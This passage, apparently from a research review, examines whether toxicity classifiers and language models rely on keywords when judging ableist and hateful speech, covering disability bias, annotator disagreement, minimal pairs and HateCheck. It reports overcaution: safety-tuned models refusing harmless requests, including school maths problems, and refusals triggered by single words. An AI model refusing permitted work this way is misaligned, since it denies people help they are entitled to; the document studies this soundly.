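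| "a blind person" | 0.39 |
| "a person" | 0.08 |
| "a tall person" | 0.03 |

The very short sentences in the table probably exaggerate the effect, since there is little else for the score to depend on. In their main test, Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, though some kinds of disability had larger effects. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057, but a rise for "an insane person" may be partly justified. The bias was real, but in ordinary sentences it was usually much smaller than the table suggests.

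The same team looked for a cause in a public dataset of comments from Jigsaw. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset, a PMI of about 1.4. The comments about mental illness also contained unusually many references to guns, homelessness and drugs. Hutchinson and colleagues suggested that these associations may contribute to the bias, but they did not test this by changing the data and retraining a model, as Dixon and colleagues did.

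By 2023, developers had models that they had trained specifically to reduce this kind of bias. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier. One was trained on Wikipedia comments and the other, called "unbiased", on Jigsaw's later data. (They also tested four programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and found bias against disability terms in those too.) They took posts about disability from Reddit and Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with words from four groups of five. The average toxicity scores were:

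| Replacement | Original version | "Unbiased" version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday disability terms, such as "autistic" and "deaf" | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical" | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Common adjectives, such as "new" | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The newer version roughly halved the score for everyday terms, but it was still about four times the score for terms such as "neurotypical". The clinical terms hardly raised the score, even though they refer to many of the same conditions as the everyday terms, so the classifiers seem to have been responding to particular words rather than to the subject of disability. The everyday group includes "mentally handicapped", which many readers would find offensive, and an average over five terms doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that term.

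Venkit and colleagues also built a test set called BITS, with 1,920 sentences made from ten templates such as "My ... neighbour has a butterfly garden". Adding an everyday disability term to these sentences raised the original version's score by 0.06 and the retrained "unbiased" version's by 0.10, so the retrained version did slightly worse on templates, though it did better on real posts. Hartmann and colleagues have since found that Perspective flagged counterspeech, so retraining does not seem to have solved the wider problem.

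### What pretraining and safety tuning may add

A prompted LLM may never have trained on a moderation dataset. Developers pretrain it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then tune it to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Either stage could teach it to associate certain words with harm, but the evidence for this is less direct than it is for classifiers.

Some of the evidence about pretraining comes from BERT, an older language model that learned from ordinary text without toxicity labels. Hutchinson and colleagues gave it sentences with a blank, such as "a deaf person is ...", and looked at its top ten suggestions. To avoid measuring a bias in their scoring program, they put each suggested word into a neutral sentence, "A person is ...", before scoring it. Most of the disability phrases produced more negative suggestions than phrases that did not mention disability.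 So negative associations with disability can come from pretraining text alone, though this test didn't measure whether they affect toxicity labels.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three newer models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, for individual neurons associated with race and ethnicity. Some neurons corresponded to group names alone, while others combined names with stereotypes or history. In all three models, neurons associated with Native Americans were also linked to words about colonialism, and some neurons associated with Black people were linked to racial slurs. When the researchers reversed the effect of selected neurons, some of the models' biased outputs changed, but much of the bias remained. The associations seem to be spread through the network, so developers probably couldn't remove them by switching off a few neurons. All three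 models had already been through instruction tuning, so the study can't show which stage of training produced the associations.

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models pretrained on more toxic text were better at classifying toxicity, and their internal features for toxicity were less entangled with other features. Filtering may therefore make a model more likely to confuse toxicity with the words and topics that accompany it, but the experiment did not test for keyword dependence.

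The effect of safety tuning is clearer, at least for refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama 3 model modified to rarely refuse requests. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, then tested it on harmless versions of the same requests. For example, they replaced a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents with one for help accessing the cabinet legally. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before the training and 100% afterwards. It refused 71% of the harmless versions when the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers.

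The 100% figure is limited evidence that models depend on particular cues, because training on nothing but refusals could teach a model to refuse everything. Even when the training data included ordinary requests, one of Xue and colleagues' retrained models refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which contain nothing resembling a harmful request. The researchers found better evidence that cues matter when they reworded the harmless requests to be less and less like the originals, and refusals in the mixed condition fell from 71% to 45%. They also found that, in a model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to the harmless versions of training requests than the questions it answered.

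*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how this could happen during training. Each time a model learns to refuse a toxic prompt, the update also changes its response to similar prompts. The measured similarity between toxic prompts and those that only look toxic was high throughout safety tuning, and needless refusals appeared early. Much the same problem arises when "aspie" appears in 118 insults and two self-descriptions. Unless the training data includes enough harmless prompts that look harmful, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference.

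In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much single words affect refusals. They studied eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, starting with harmless prompts that the models refused. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method rated as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. They then scored 71,583 words by how far each one, added to the end of a harmless prompt, pushed the internal state of a Qwen model towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked near the top. Finally, they took the ten highest-scoring words from one version of this ranking and added them, one at a time, to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral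 words.

In the same Qwen model, the word's influence on refusal arose mostly in the later layers, after the network had processed the word. The effect therefore isn't simply built into the word from the start, and later processing could in principle take the context into account. The eight models' rankings agreed only moderately, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. Zhang and colleagues say they did not show that safety tuning causes this sensitivity, and they suggest repeating the measurement at several points during tuning to see when it appears.

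All three studies of safety tuning measured refusals, not labels. A model that refuses a harmless question because it contains a slur might also label a quoted sentence ableist for the same reason, but the tasks are different, and a model could be overcautious in one and not the other. A direct test would compare the labels a model gives the same sentences before and after safety tuning.

Researchers have barely begun to study which parts of a classifier produce its toxicity labels. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) described mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's output to its internal parts, as unexplored for toxicity classification. The paper then examined which of a classifier's attention heads (components that pass information between words) matter most for performance and which are most vulnerable to deliberately altered text.

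*Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity classifier from a language model's internal features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. The method picks the features that are active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flags new text that activates them. The classifier is unusually easy to inspect because a reviewer can trace every flag to a feature and a position in the text. But choosing features by how often they accompany toxic text is very close to ranking words by PMI, so on Waseem and Hovy's tweets the same procedure might well choose a feature for football.

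### When the speaker is missing

Some keyword dependence would remain even with perfect training, because the text often doesn't reveal who is speaking. Suppose that a word is harmful in 5% of uses by insiders, meaning members of the group it refers to, and in 60% of uses by outsiders. If insiders write a share *q* of all the uses, the chance that a given use is harmful is:

p(harm) = 0.05q + 0.60(1 − q)

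| Share of uses by insiders | Chance that a use is harmful |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 + 0.03 = 7.75% |
| 70% | 0.035 + 0.18 = 21.5% |
| 10% | 0.005 + 0.54 = 54.5% |

The first row might describe a support forum and the last a gaming site. If the classifier can detect only that the word is present, and false alarms and misses are equally bad, it should flag the word whenever the chance of harm is above 50%, which happens when insiders write less than about 18% of the uses. On the gaming site, this classifier does best by flagging every use. A platform that considers a miss worse than a false alarm should set a lower threshold, perhaps 20%, and would then flag every use in the second case as well.

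This is a real defence of relying on words, but it covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Most texts contain more than one word. Suppose that "I'm an" comes before the word in 40% of insider uses and 2% of outsider uses. On the gaming site, Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who writes "I'm an ..." is an insider:

p(insider | "I'm an") = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.69

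If the phrase indicates nothing else about harm, the chance that the post is harmful falls from 54.5% to about 22%. A classifier that still flags the post fails to use evidence in the text. Relying on the keyword is even harder to justify for a prompted LLM that receives the surrounding sentences or a description of the speaker.

The defence also assumes that the classifier's training data came from the kind of place where it is used. A model trained on the gaming site would put the chance of harm at 54.5% on the support forum too, where the true figure is 7.75%. If it flagged every use there, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. In a real case, Wiegand and colleagues' classifier made the same mistake when it labelled 70% of football tweets abusive.

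Even where flagging every use is the best guess on average, the error rate is higher for insiders, the people the rule is supposed to protect. Out of 1,000 uses on the gaming site, insiders write 100, of which 95 are harmless, and outsiders write 900, of which 360 are harmless. Flagging everything is right 545 times, but it wrongly flags 95% of insiders' uses and 40% of outsiders'. The number of correct answers isn't enough to decide whether that's acceptable, because it also depends on what a flag leads to.

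Human annotators can also lack information about the speaker. One sentence in AUTALIC used a functioning label, a term such as "high-functioning" that sorts autistic people by how well they seem to cope. Rizvi and colleagues regard these labels as ableist. The annotators disagreed strongly about this sentence, and it was hard to tell whether the poster was autistic, even with the neighbouring sentences. Rizvi and colleagues eventually classed it and similar sentences as not ableist, because flagging them could censor a self-diagnosed autistic person who was asking for advice.

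## How human annotators reach a label

Researchers score models against human labels and also treat the annotators as an example for models to follow. They argue that humans weigh the context, the speaker and the harm, while models match words. For autism, most of the evidence for this contrast comes from AUTALIC, the Reddit dataset by Rizvi and colleagues. Its annotators weighed context partly because the team told them to.

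### From a Reddit search to a label

Rizvi and colleagues collected AUTALIC's 2,400 sentences in January 2024 by searching Reddit for their 20 terms. The sentences come from 192 forums. Four of the five largest sources are autism forums, such as r/Aspergers, but together they supply only about 11% of the sentences. The researchers also saved the sentence after each one and usually the sentence before it.

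The nine annotators were undergraduates who volunteered in return for research experience, mentoring and credit as authors. At least three identified as neurodivergent. The researchers split them at random into teams of three and gave each team 800 sentences to label over four weeks.

First, the annotators attended an online orientation. It covered the medical model and its links to Nazi eugenics, then the neurodiversity movement. It also included guidance on specific phrases: "This vaccine causes autism" counts as ableist because of the stigma the claim has spread, "That's so autistic" depends on context, and "aspie" can be a self-description. A glossary, which grew to 34 entries with the annotators' help, defined terms such as "AuDHD" (having both autism and ADHD).

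The annotators labelled each sentence "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context". The last label also covered sentences unrelated to autism. They were told to judge only the target sentence, but to use the sentences around it to work out, for example, whether the writer was being sarcastic or talking to other autistic people. Discussions within the autistic community and posts by autistic people asking for help counted as "not ableist" under the instructions.

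An annotator who marks "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out" as acceptable may have thought about who is speaking and whom the sentence could hurt, or may have reached the same label by applying a rule.

The annotators gave 7,200 labels: 1,023 "ableist", 5,582 "not ableist" and 595 "needs more context". Rizvi and colleagues merged the last two categories and took the majority vote, which left 242 sentences labeled "ableist". "Not ableist" in the final dataset can therefore mean that a sentence is harmless, off topic or impossible to judge.

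With labels in these proportions, the average kappa of 0.25 means that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time, against 76% by chance. Combined with the totals, this gives a rough estimate of how the votes fell:

| Votes for "ableist" | Sentences (estimated) | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 60 | Ableist |
| 2 of 3 | 180 | Ableist |
| 1 of 3 | 480 | Not ableist |
| 0 of 3 | 1,680 | Not ableist |

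The estimate treats the three teams as one, so the exact numbers could be somewhat different. But the totals alone imply that for at least 297 sentences, one annotator voted "ableist" and was outvoted. Fewer sentences than that were labeled ableist, and annotators were probably unanimous about only a quarter of them.

### What the annotators disagreed on

Rizvi and colleagues looked at 100 of the most disputed sentences. In 48 of them, the writer used medical-model terms or stereotypes. Others needed more context than the neighbouring sentences provided.

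One disputed sentence begins "ABA can be very beneficial to low-functioning autists". ABA (applied behaviour analysis) is a therapy that aims to reduce autistic behaviours, and many autistic people oppose it. Another disputed sentence reads "Autism or ADHD or otherwise, you still have to learn basic etiquette." An annotator noted that this requires autistic people to learn other people's manners without expecting anything in return. Some readers would call it ordinary advice. Neither sentence contains a slur, and knowing more about the speaker would probably not settle how to label either one, because the dispute is over what counts as devaluing autistic people.

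Annotators may also disagree with themselves. In a preliminary study of different labelling schemes, their agreement with their own labels averaged −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Rizvi and colleagues report 0.21 for AUTALIC. If people are that inconsistent, some of the disagreement between them is noise and doesn't need to be explained by their identities or values.

### From graded to binary labels

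The same research group studied the labelling process in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025). They had six people label sentences from Twitter and Reddit that contained "autism", "autistic" or "retard". Five were graduate students and one was an expert on hate speech detection. Four of the six were neurodivergent.

In the first round, the annotators labelled sentences as explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist or not ableist. The second round added a category for unrelated sentences, and the third separated ableism in general from speech against autistic people. The fourth reduced the labels to anti-autistic, not anti-autistic and unrelated. In the fifth, annotators answered a series of questions, and a formula they could not see turned the answers into a score. In the sixth, they chose the more ableist sentence from each pair.

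Agreement among annotators rose from about −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second, and eventually to a moderate level. The binary scale did best overall, while comparing pairs did worst and took twice as long. The researchers converted every scheme to a yes-or-no label before comparing them, so offering fewer options doesn't by itself explain the rise. But each round used new sentences, and the annotators discussed disagreements after every round, so practice, discussion and revised definitions could all have contributed.

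Group pressure may have contributed too. Annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they were labelling together. Working alone in the third round, half of them had marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they labelled all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic. Some had presumably learned from the others, and some may have gone along with them.

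The discussions also showed how the annotators decided. Some tried to identify which forum a post came from and whether its writer was autistic. Some looked for slurs and checked how the writer was using them. Others asked what harm the sentence might do to autistic people. These strategies roughly match the intent, wording and impact standards, and the six annotators used a mix of all three although they had the same training.

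The guidelines were also mixed. For part of the study, they defined explicitly ableist sentences as those using slurs such as "lame", "insane" and "moron". An annotator who followed this keyword rule literally would flag a sentence that only quoted one of these words. In AUTALIC, the same group told annotators to consider how the writer used the word.

### Opinions and instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a view that the researchers have written down. Descriptive labels can show how opinions vary, as a survey does, so disagreement between annotators may reflect a real difference of opinion. Prescriptive labels suit a platform that wants a model to enforce its policy, and disagreement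 then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

To show how much the instructions matter, they divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech | 94% | 0.78 |
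| A short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement among annotators. Those who received it disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving their own opinions, so they were probably relying on their own opinions too.

AUTALIC is meant to be prescriptive, since annotators are given one view of autism in an orientation and asked to apply it. Yet its kappa of 0.25 is close to those of the two groups without detailed guidelines. This may be partly because ableism is harder to judge than hate speech, and kappa also tends to be low when one label is rare. But AUTALIC's written definition was a single sentence, with a few rules and examples, so the annotators must often have had to fill gaps themselves. Rizvi and colleagues also found that annotators who finished sooner after the orientation agreed more with the others (a correlation of −0.64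 between completion time and agreement). The slower annotators may have forgotten some of the instructions, although nine people are too few to rule out other differences between fast and slow workers.

This matters when researchers compare people with models. Suppose a model receives only the question "Is this sentence ableist toward autistic people?" and flags a community discussion that the annotators labeled not ableist. It may have flagged the discussion because of a particular word, or because it wasn't given the rule on community discussions. Some of the AUTALIC experiments reduce this difference by giving the model the annotators' instructions. It would also help to know which rule the annotators applied to each sentence, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotation projects rarely record this.

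### When people respond to surface cues

People without such instructions often respond to surface features too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used hate speech datasets. Toxicity labels correlated with markers of African American English, and models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. The words had not changed, so the original labels must have depended partly on how the tweets sounded to annotators who weren't thinking about the speaker. However, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about the speaker can also feed annotators' prejudices.

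Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues later asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then measured their beliefs (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021). Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing or dialect, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more offensive (0.45). Race itself made less difference, with Black annotators giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59.

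Keywords can't explain those differences, because everyone read the same polite sentences. The other ten posts are better evidence of how surface cues affect labels. Five were harmless posts in African American English, which more conservative annotators tended to rate as more toxic. The other five were harmless posts with swearing, including one about mosquito bites that "fucking hurt", and annotators with more traditional values rated those as more toxic. How much a surface cue affects a label therefore depends on the annotator. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found that racist beliefs had an effect in the same direction.

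Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such patterns in four large datasets, using more than 300 measures of each text along with the annotators' characteristics. In one dataset of Reddit comments, people gave higher offensiveness ratings to comments with more hateful words, and the effect was stronger among older annotators. In another, ethnic slurs predicted higher hate ratings. These results are limited evidence that annotators depend on keywords, because comments full of hateful words usually are more hateful. In a third dataset, no feature of the text had a reliable effect of its own in both halves of the annotator pool, though several mattered in combination with the annotators' characteristics. In the Reddit comments, words for moral failings went with *lower* ratings, apparently because people often used them ironically or in arguing about right and wrong,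 and at least some annotators took this into account.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested the effect of context. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the title of the discussion and the comment it replied to. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, the label changed to toxic for nine and to non-toxic for four. In one example, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" looks like abuse on its own, but the previous comment shows that the writer is asking how someone might misread an emblem with a flame on it.

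The five per cent figure is small because nearly all of the comments were harmless in any context. Of the 11 comments that people called toxic without context, four lost the label when others saw the context. Of the 16 that people called toxic with context, nine had not been called toxic without it. Context therefore affected a large share of the toxic labels, though some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement between different people, since each group had only three workers per comment. A second group without context would have shown how much the labels vary for that reason. In a larger experiment with 20,000 comments, the share labelled toxic rose from 0.6% without context to 1.5% with it, but the two groups labelled different comments.

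Pavlopoulos and colleagues also noticed that workers tended to ignore the preceding conversation altogether when shown more of it. The researchers got workers to read the previous comment by asking whether it was more or less toxic than the one they were labelling.

### Weighting annotators by traits and attitudes

If annotators' beliefs affect their labels, researchers could give some annotators more say than others. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, tried this with AUTALIC, using three tests:

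- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) has 50 statements, such as "I often notice small sounds when others do not", and measures autistic traits.
- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale (SATA) has 26 statements, for example about whether autistic people should have children, and measures explicit acceptance.
- The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people pair autism with pleasant and unpleasant words, as an indication of implicit bias.

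The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and inverted the IAT, so that a high value means little bias. The average of the three is an annotator's trust score:

R = (AQ + SATA + IAT) / 3

They then divided each annotator's R by the average for that person's team to get a weight, W. A sentence counts as ableist if the weighted average of its votes is above 0.5:

weighted average = sum of (W × vote) / sum of W

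The weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168, which is too narrow a range to overturn the majority label when all three of a sentence's annotators gave a valid yes-or-no vote. The weights in a team add up to 3, so one annotator would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two. Any difference between the weighted and majority labels must have another source, perhaps sentences with missing votes, where the weights could break a tie.

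Unsurprisingly, then, the effect was tiny. Across 56 combinations of models and prompts, the models' kappa averaged 0.012 lower against the weighted labels than against the majority labels, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The drop appeared in 84% of the combinations, and the researchers report it as highly significant, but the 56 results are far from independent because they come from eight models and one set of sentences.

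Rizvi and colleagues' own checks give little support to their conclusion that majority voting underweights autistic and autism-accepting perspectives. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference. Weighting by explicit acceptance alone slightly raised the models' kappa, because the more accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. The drop in kappa came from the measure of implicit bias. A lower kappa means that the models agree less with the weighted labels, but it doesn't show that those labels are more accurate.

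The three annotators whose AQ scores fell in the range typical of autistic people had a kappa of 0.208 with each other, so there was no single autistic view for a model to match. They also varied more in implicit bias than the other six. Among the annotators with the most implicit bias, kappa was 0.016, close to chance. One of these annotators gave 99.3% of the items a label other than neutral, compared with 28% to 44% for everyone else. AUTALIC's published totals are too low for these rates, so the researchers probably counted labels differently in the two papers. Someone who flags nearly everything is unreliable whatever their IAT score, and checking how often each person used each label would have revealed the problem.

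### Who should define the reference label

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, argue that disagreement over subjective content reflects annotators' identities and experiences and "is not noise", and that a majority label hides it. They propose a model that learns how much each demographic characteristic matters and predicts the spread of labels. They also found that prompted LLMs failed to reproduce the structure of human disagreement, even when asked to reason step by step. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) goes further, treating every annotation as a valid perspective and assuming no single correct label.

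Treating every label as a perspective seems too generous to annotators. The person who flagged 99.3% of the items was probably not expressing a perspective on each one. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, takes a more careful approach. It reviews a sample of disagreements one by one and separates plain errors from cases where both answers were right, cases that followed from an earlier disagreement, and cases that none of these explained. The review was so slow that it covered only a small part of the data.

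The evidence also casts some doubt on how far demographic groups explain disagreement. In the two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed in full, characteristics such as age, gender and race had no reliable effect individually, but they mattered in combination or for particular kinds of text. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports nearly identical average hate scores from white and non-white annotators, 0.07 and 0.03 on a scale where the typical spread was about 2.3. Groups with matching averages can still differ over particular sentences, and those sentences may matter most to the people they describe.

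Disability may be an example of this. *DisaBench* (2026) tests how language models' answers harm disabled people. Four annotators rated its prompts for harm, and each gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. Agreement on whether the models' answers were harmful averaged a kappa of 0.31 and was lowest for pity, at 0.09. Sentences like "You're so brave for living with a disability" belong in or near the pity category, so a yes-or-no reference label for them will depend heavily on who the annotators are.

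One answer, which suits a label meant to capture impact, is to give priority to the people whom the speech could hurt. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) does this by separately predicting how different groups of annotators would judge speech about a particular group, so that a moderator can choose to follow the judgment of the group at risk. A majority vote gives no such priority. If AUTALIC had one autistic annotator on each team, two non-autistic colleagues could outvote that person every time. But three autistic students whose agreement had a kappa of 0.208 can't represent autistic people in general, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) similarly notes that attitudes toward reclaimed slurs vary within communities.

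A platform still has to decide whether to hide a post, so it needs a rule for turning divided opinions into one answer. Researchers don't always need a single answer. Rizvi and colleagues released every individual AUTALIC label, so others can score a model against each annotator, or only on sentences where the annotators agreed. The second option is better for testing whether a model depends on keywords, because an error on a unanimous sentence is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion. AUTALIC has plenty of unanimously harmless sentences for studying false alarms, but probably only about 60 unanimously ableist ones for studying misses, which is not many.

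## How to test whether a model relied on keywords

A model can wrongly flag a sentence that contains a keyword without relying on the keyword. Suppose it flags "My boss says aspies can't manage people. He's wrong.", which has the reference label "harmless". The word "aspies" looks like the cause, but the model might have failed to connect "He's wrong" with the boss's claim, applied a standard on which repeating the claim does harm even when the writer rejects it, or flagged nearly everything about autism. If it flags "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out", it might lack the information that autistic people use the word for themselves.

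### Why errors don't reveal their cause

Error counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that classifiers gave some of their highest hate scores to real tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate. This finding is useful to know before deploying a classifier, but it doesn't show whether particular words in the tweets raised the scores.

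A model may flag every post that contains a keyword without relying on the keyword. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran several systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. WildGuard, a safety model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every post in which the slur was reclaimed and nearly all the derogatory posts. This looks like pure keyword matching, but the test had no posts without slurs, so a model that flagged any text would have produced almost the same result.

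Sometimes a model applies a different definition of hate speech from the benchmark's. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models on 3,728 short sentences. All four got the same 26 sentences wrong, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." The benchmark counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech, and the models apparently used a broader definition.

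A model that doesn't recognise slurs can show the opposite pattern to one that relies on them. In one language covered by *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, OpenAI's o3 caught 85% of direct threats but only 45% of hateful sentences containing slurs. A DeepSeek model caught 64% of the threats and none of the sentences with slurs. A model that relied on slurs should catch those sentences easily, so these two probably didn't recognise the local words.

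Error rates can also lead a tester to blame the wrong word. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found that Google's had an extreme false alarm rate on texts about Muslims. They expected swapping in a word such as "Muslim" to raise its scores a lot, but it didn't. They suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the false alarms.

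### Minimal pairs

The swap that Hartmann and colleagues used produces a **minimal pair**, two texts that differ in only one respect. If their scores differ by more than the model's scores normally vary between runs, the change must have caused the difference. A pair can keep the meaning roughly constant and change the word, or keep the word and change the speaker or the stance. Doing both gives four sentences. The scores below come from two imaginary models and run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

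| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "My boss says aspies can't manage people. He's right." | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "My boss says aspies can't manage people. He's wrong." | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "My boss says autistic people can't manage people. He's right." | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| "My boss says autistic people can't manage people. He's wrong." | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Both models give the original sentence 0.80, so an error count would treat them as identical. Two differences in average score tell them apart:

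effect of the word = average score with "aspies" − average score with "autistic people"

effect of the stance = average score with "He's right" − average score with "He's wrong"

For Model A, the effect of the word is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, and the effect of the stance is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. For Model B, the effects are 0.05 and 0.10.

Model A's averages hide how much its response to stance depends on the word used. When the sentence says "autistic people", changing the stance moves the score by 0.50, so the model can distinguish agreement from disagreement. With "aspies", the same change moves it by only 0.10. The word nearly cancels the effect of stance, as we would expect if the model relied on keywords. Model B makes the same error for a different reason. It barely responds to the writer's disagreement in any of the sentences. It could still depend on another phrase, such as "can't manage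 people", but this test can't detect that phrase's effect because all four sentences contain it.

A word's large effect on the score isn't always a fault. "Aspie" is a controversial word, and somebody might reasonably give it a slightly higher score than "autistic people". *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) has a more extreme example. The researchers tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, made by combining names for 125 groups, some of them slurs, with hateful, positive and neutral phrases. For most systems, positive sentences without slurs scored below 0.02 on average. For positive sentences with racial slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.018 to 0.142.

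Claude's scores clearly depended on the slur. But few people would use a slur for a group while sincerely praising it, and Fasching and Lelkes class these sentences as implicit hate. By their standard, Claude was right and OpenAI's service was wrong. A minimal pair shows what a score depends on, but people have to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

It is also hard to change only one thing about a post. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether information about the speaker affected hate speech labels. They added an introduction naming one of five ethnicities, such as "The Indian person said", to 3,000 posts. GPT-4-turbo changed its label for about 2% of posts, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B for 12% to 24%. But the introduction also turns a statement into a report of what someone else said, which may be why some labels changed. A version beginning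 "A person said" would have helped to separate the two effects.

Their other method, having a language model rewrite the posts in dialect, changed 8% to 11% of GPT-4-turbo's labels. These pairs are even less minimal. In "British" dialect, a post about wanting to shoot children became one recommending "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". Llama-3-8B labelled the original hateful and the rewrite not hateful, but the rewrite no longer threatens to shoot anyone.

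Malik and colleagues treat every changed label as a sign of brittleness. That makes sense when the speaker's ethnicity is irrelevant to the post. But the speaker matters when a post uses a reclaimed slur, and a model that never changed its label would be failing. So a test of sensitivity to the speaker needs reference labels for both versions of each text.

### Test suites

A single set of four sentences can be unrepresentative, so researchers build test suites of hundreds or thousands of sentences. The best known for hate speech is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which is based on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. It has 29 tests, each for one way of using language. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats or slurs. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "No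 [group] deserves to die."

Most of HateCheck's sentences come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, including disabled people. Five annotators checked each sentence and agreed closely (kappa = 0.93), and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 3,728. This agreement makes errors on HateCheck easier to interpret than errors on AUTALIC, whose annotators often disagreed. The drawback is that HateCheck leaves out cases on which reasonable people disagree, such as jokes, and anything that depends on a wider conversation.

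Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows how many sentences the commercial services classified correctly.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with profanity | Hateful | 100% | 1% |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 98% | 100% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% | 50% |
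| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 4% | 96% |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 16% | 80% |

The results for hateful sentences need to be read alongside those for the matching non-hateful ones. SiftNinja's good results on negation don't show that it handles negation, because it flagged only 9% of all the hateful sentences and so would pass most sentences with or without a "no". Perspective did well on both tests of profanity, so it must have used something other than the swear word to tell the two uses apart. With slurs, it flagged 66% of the hateful uses and 72% of the reclaimed ones, so it wasn't distinguishing attack from reclamation.

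One version of BERT correctly classified all 15 reclaimed uses of the b-word but misclassified all 47 reclaimed uses of "queer" and two homophobic slurs. The particular word probably mattered, because a general inability to recognise reclamation would not produce such a sharp split. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models "to some extent" use simple keyword rules, but caution that the suite gives only indirect evidence about the source of errors. The two versions of BERT had the same architecture but different training data, and they failed on different tests, which suggests that the data was at least partly responsible.

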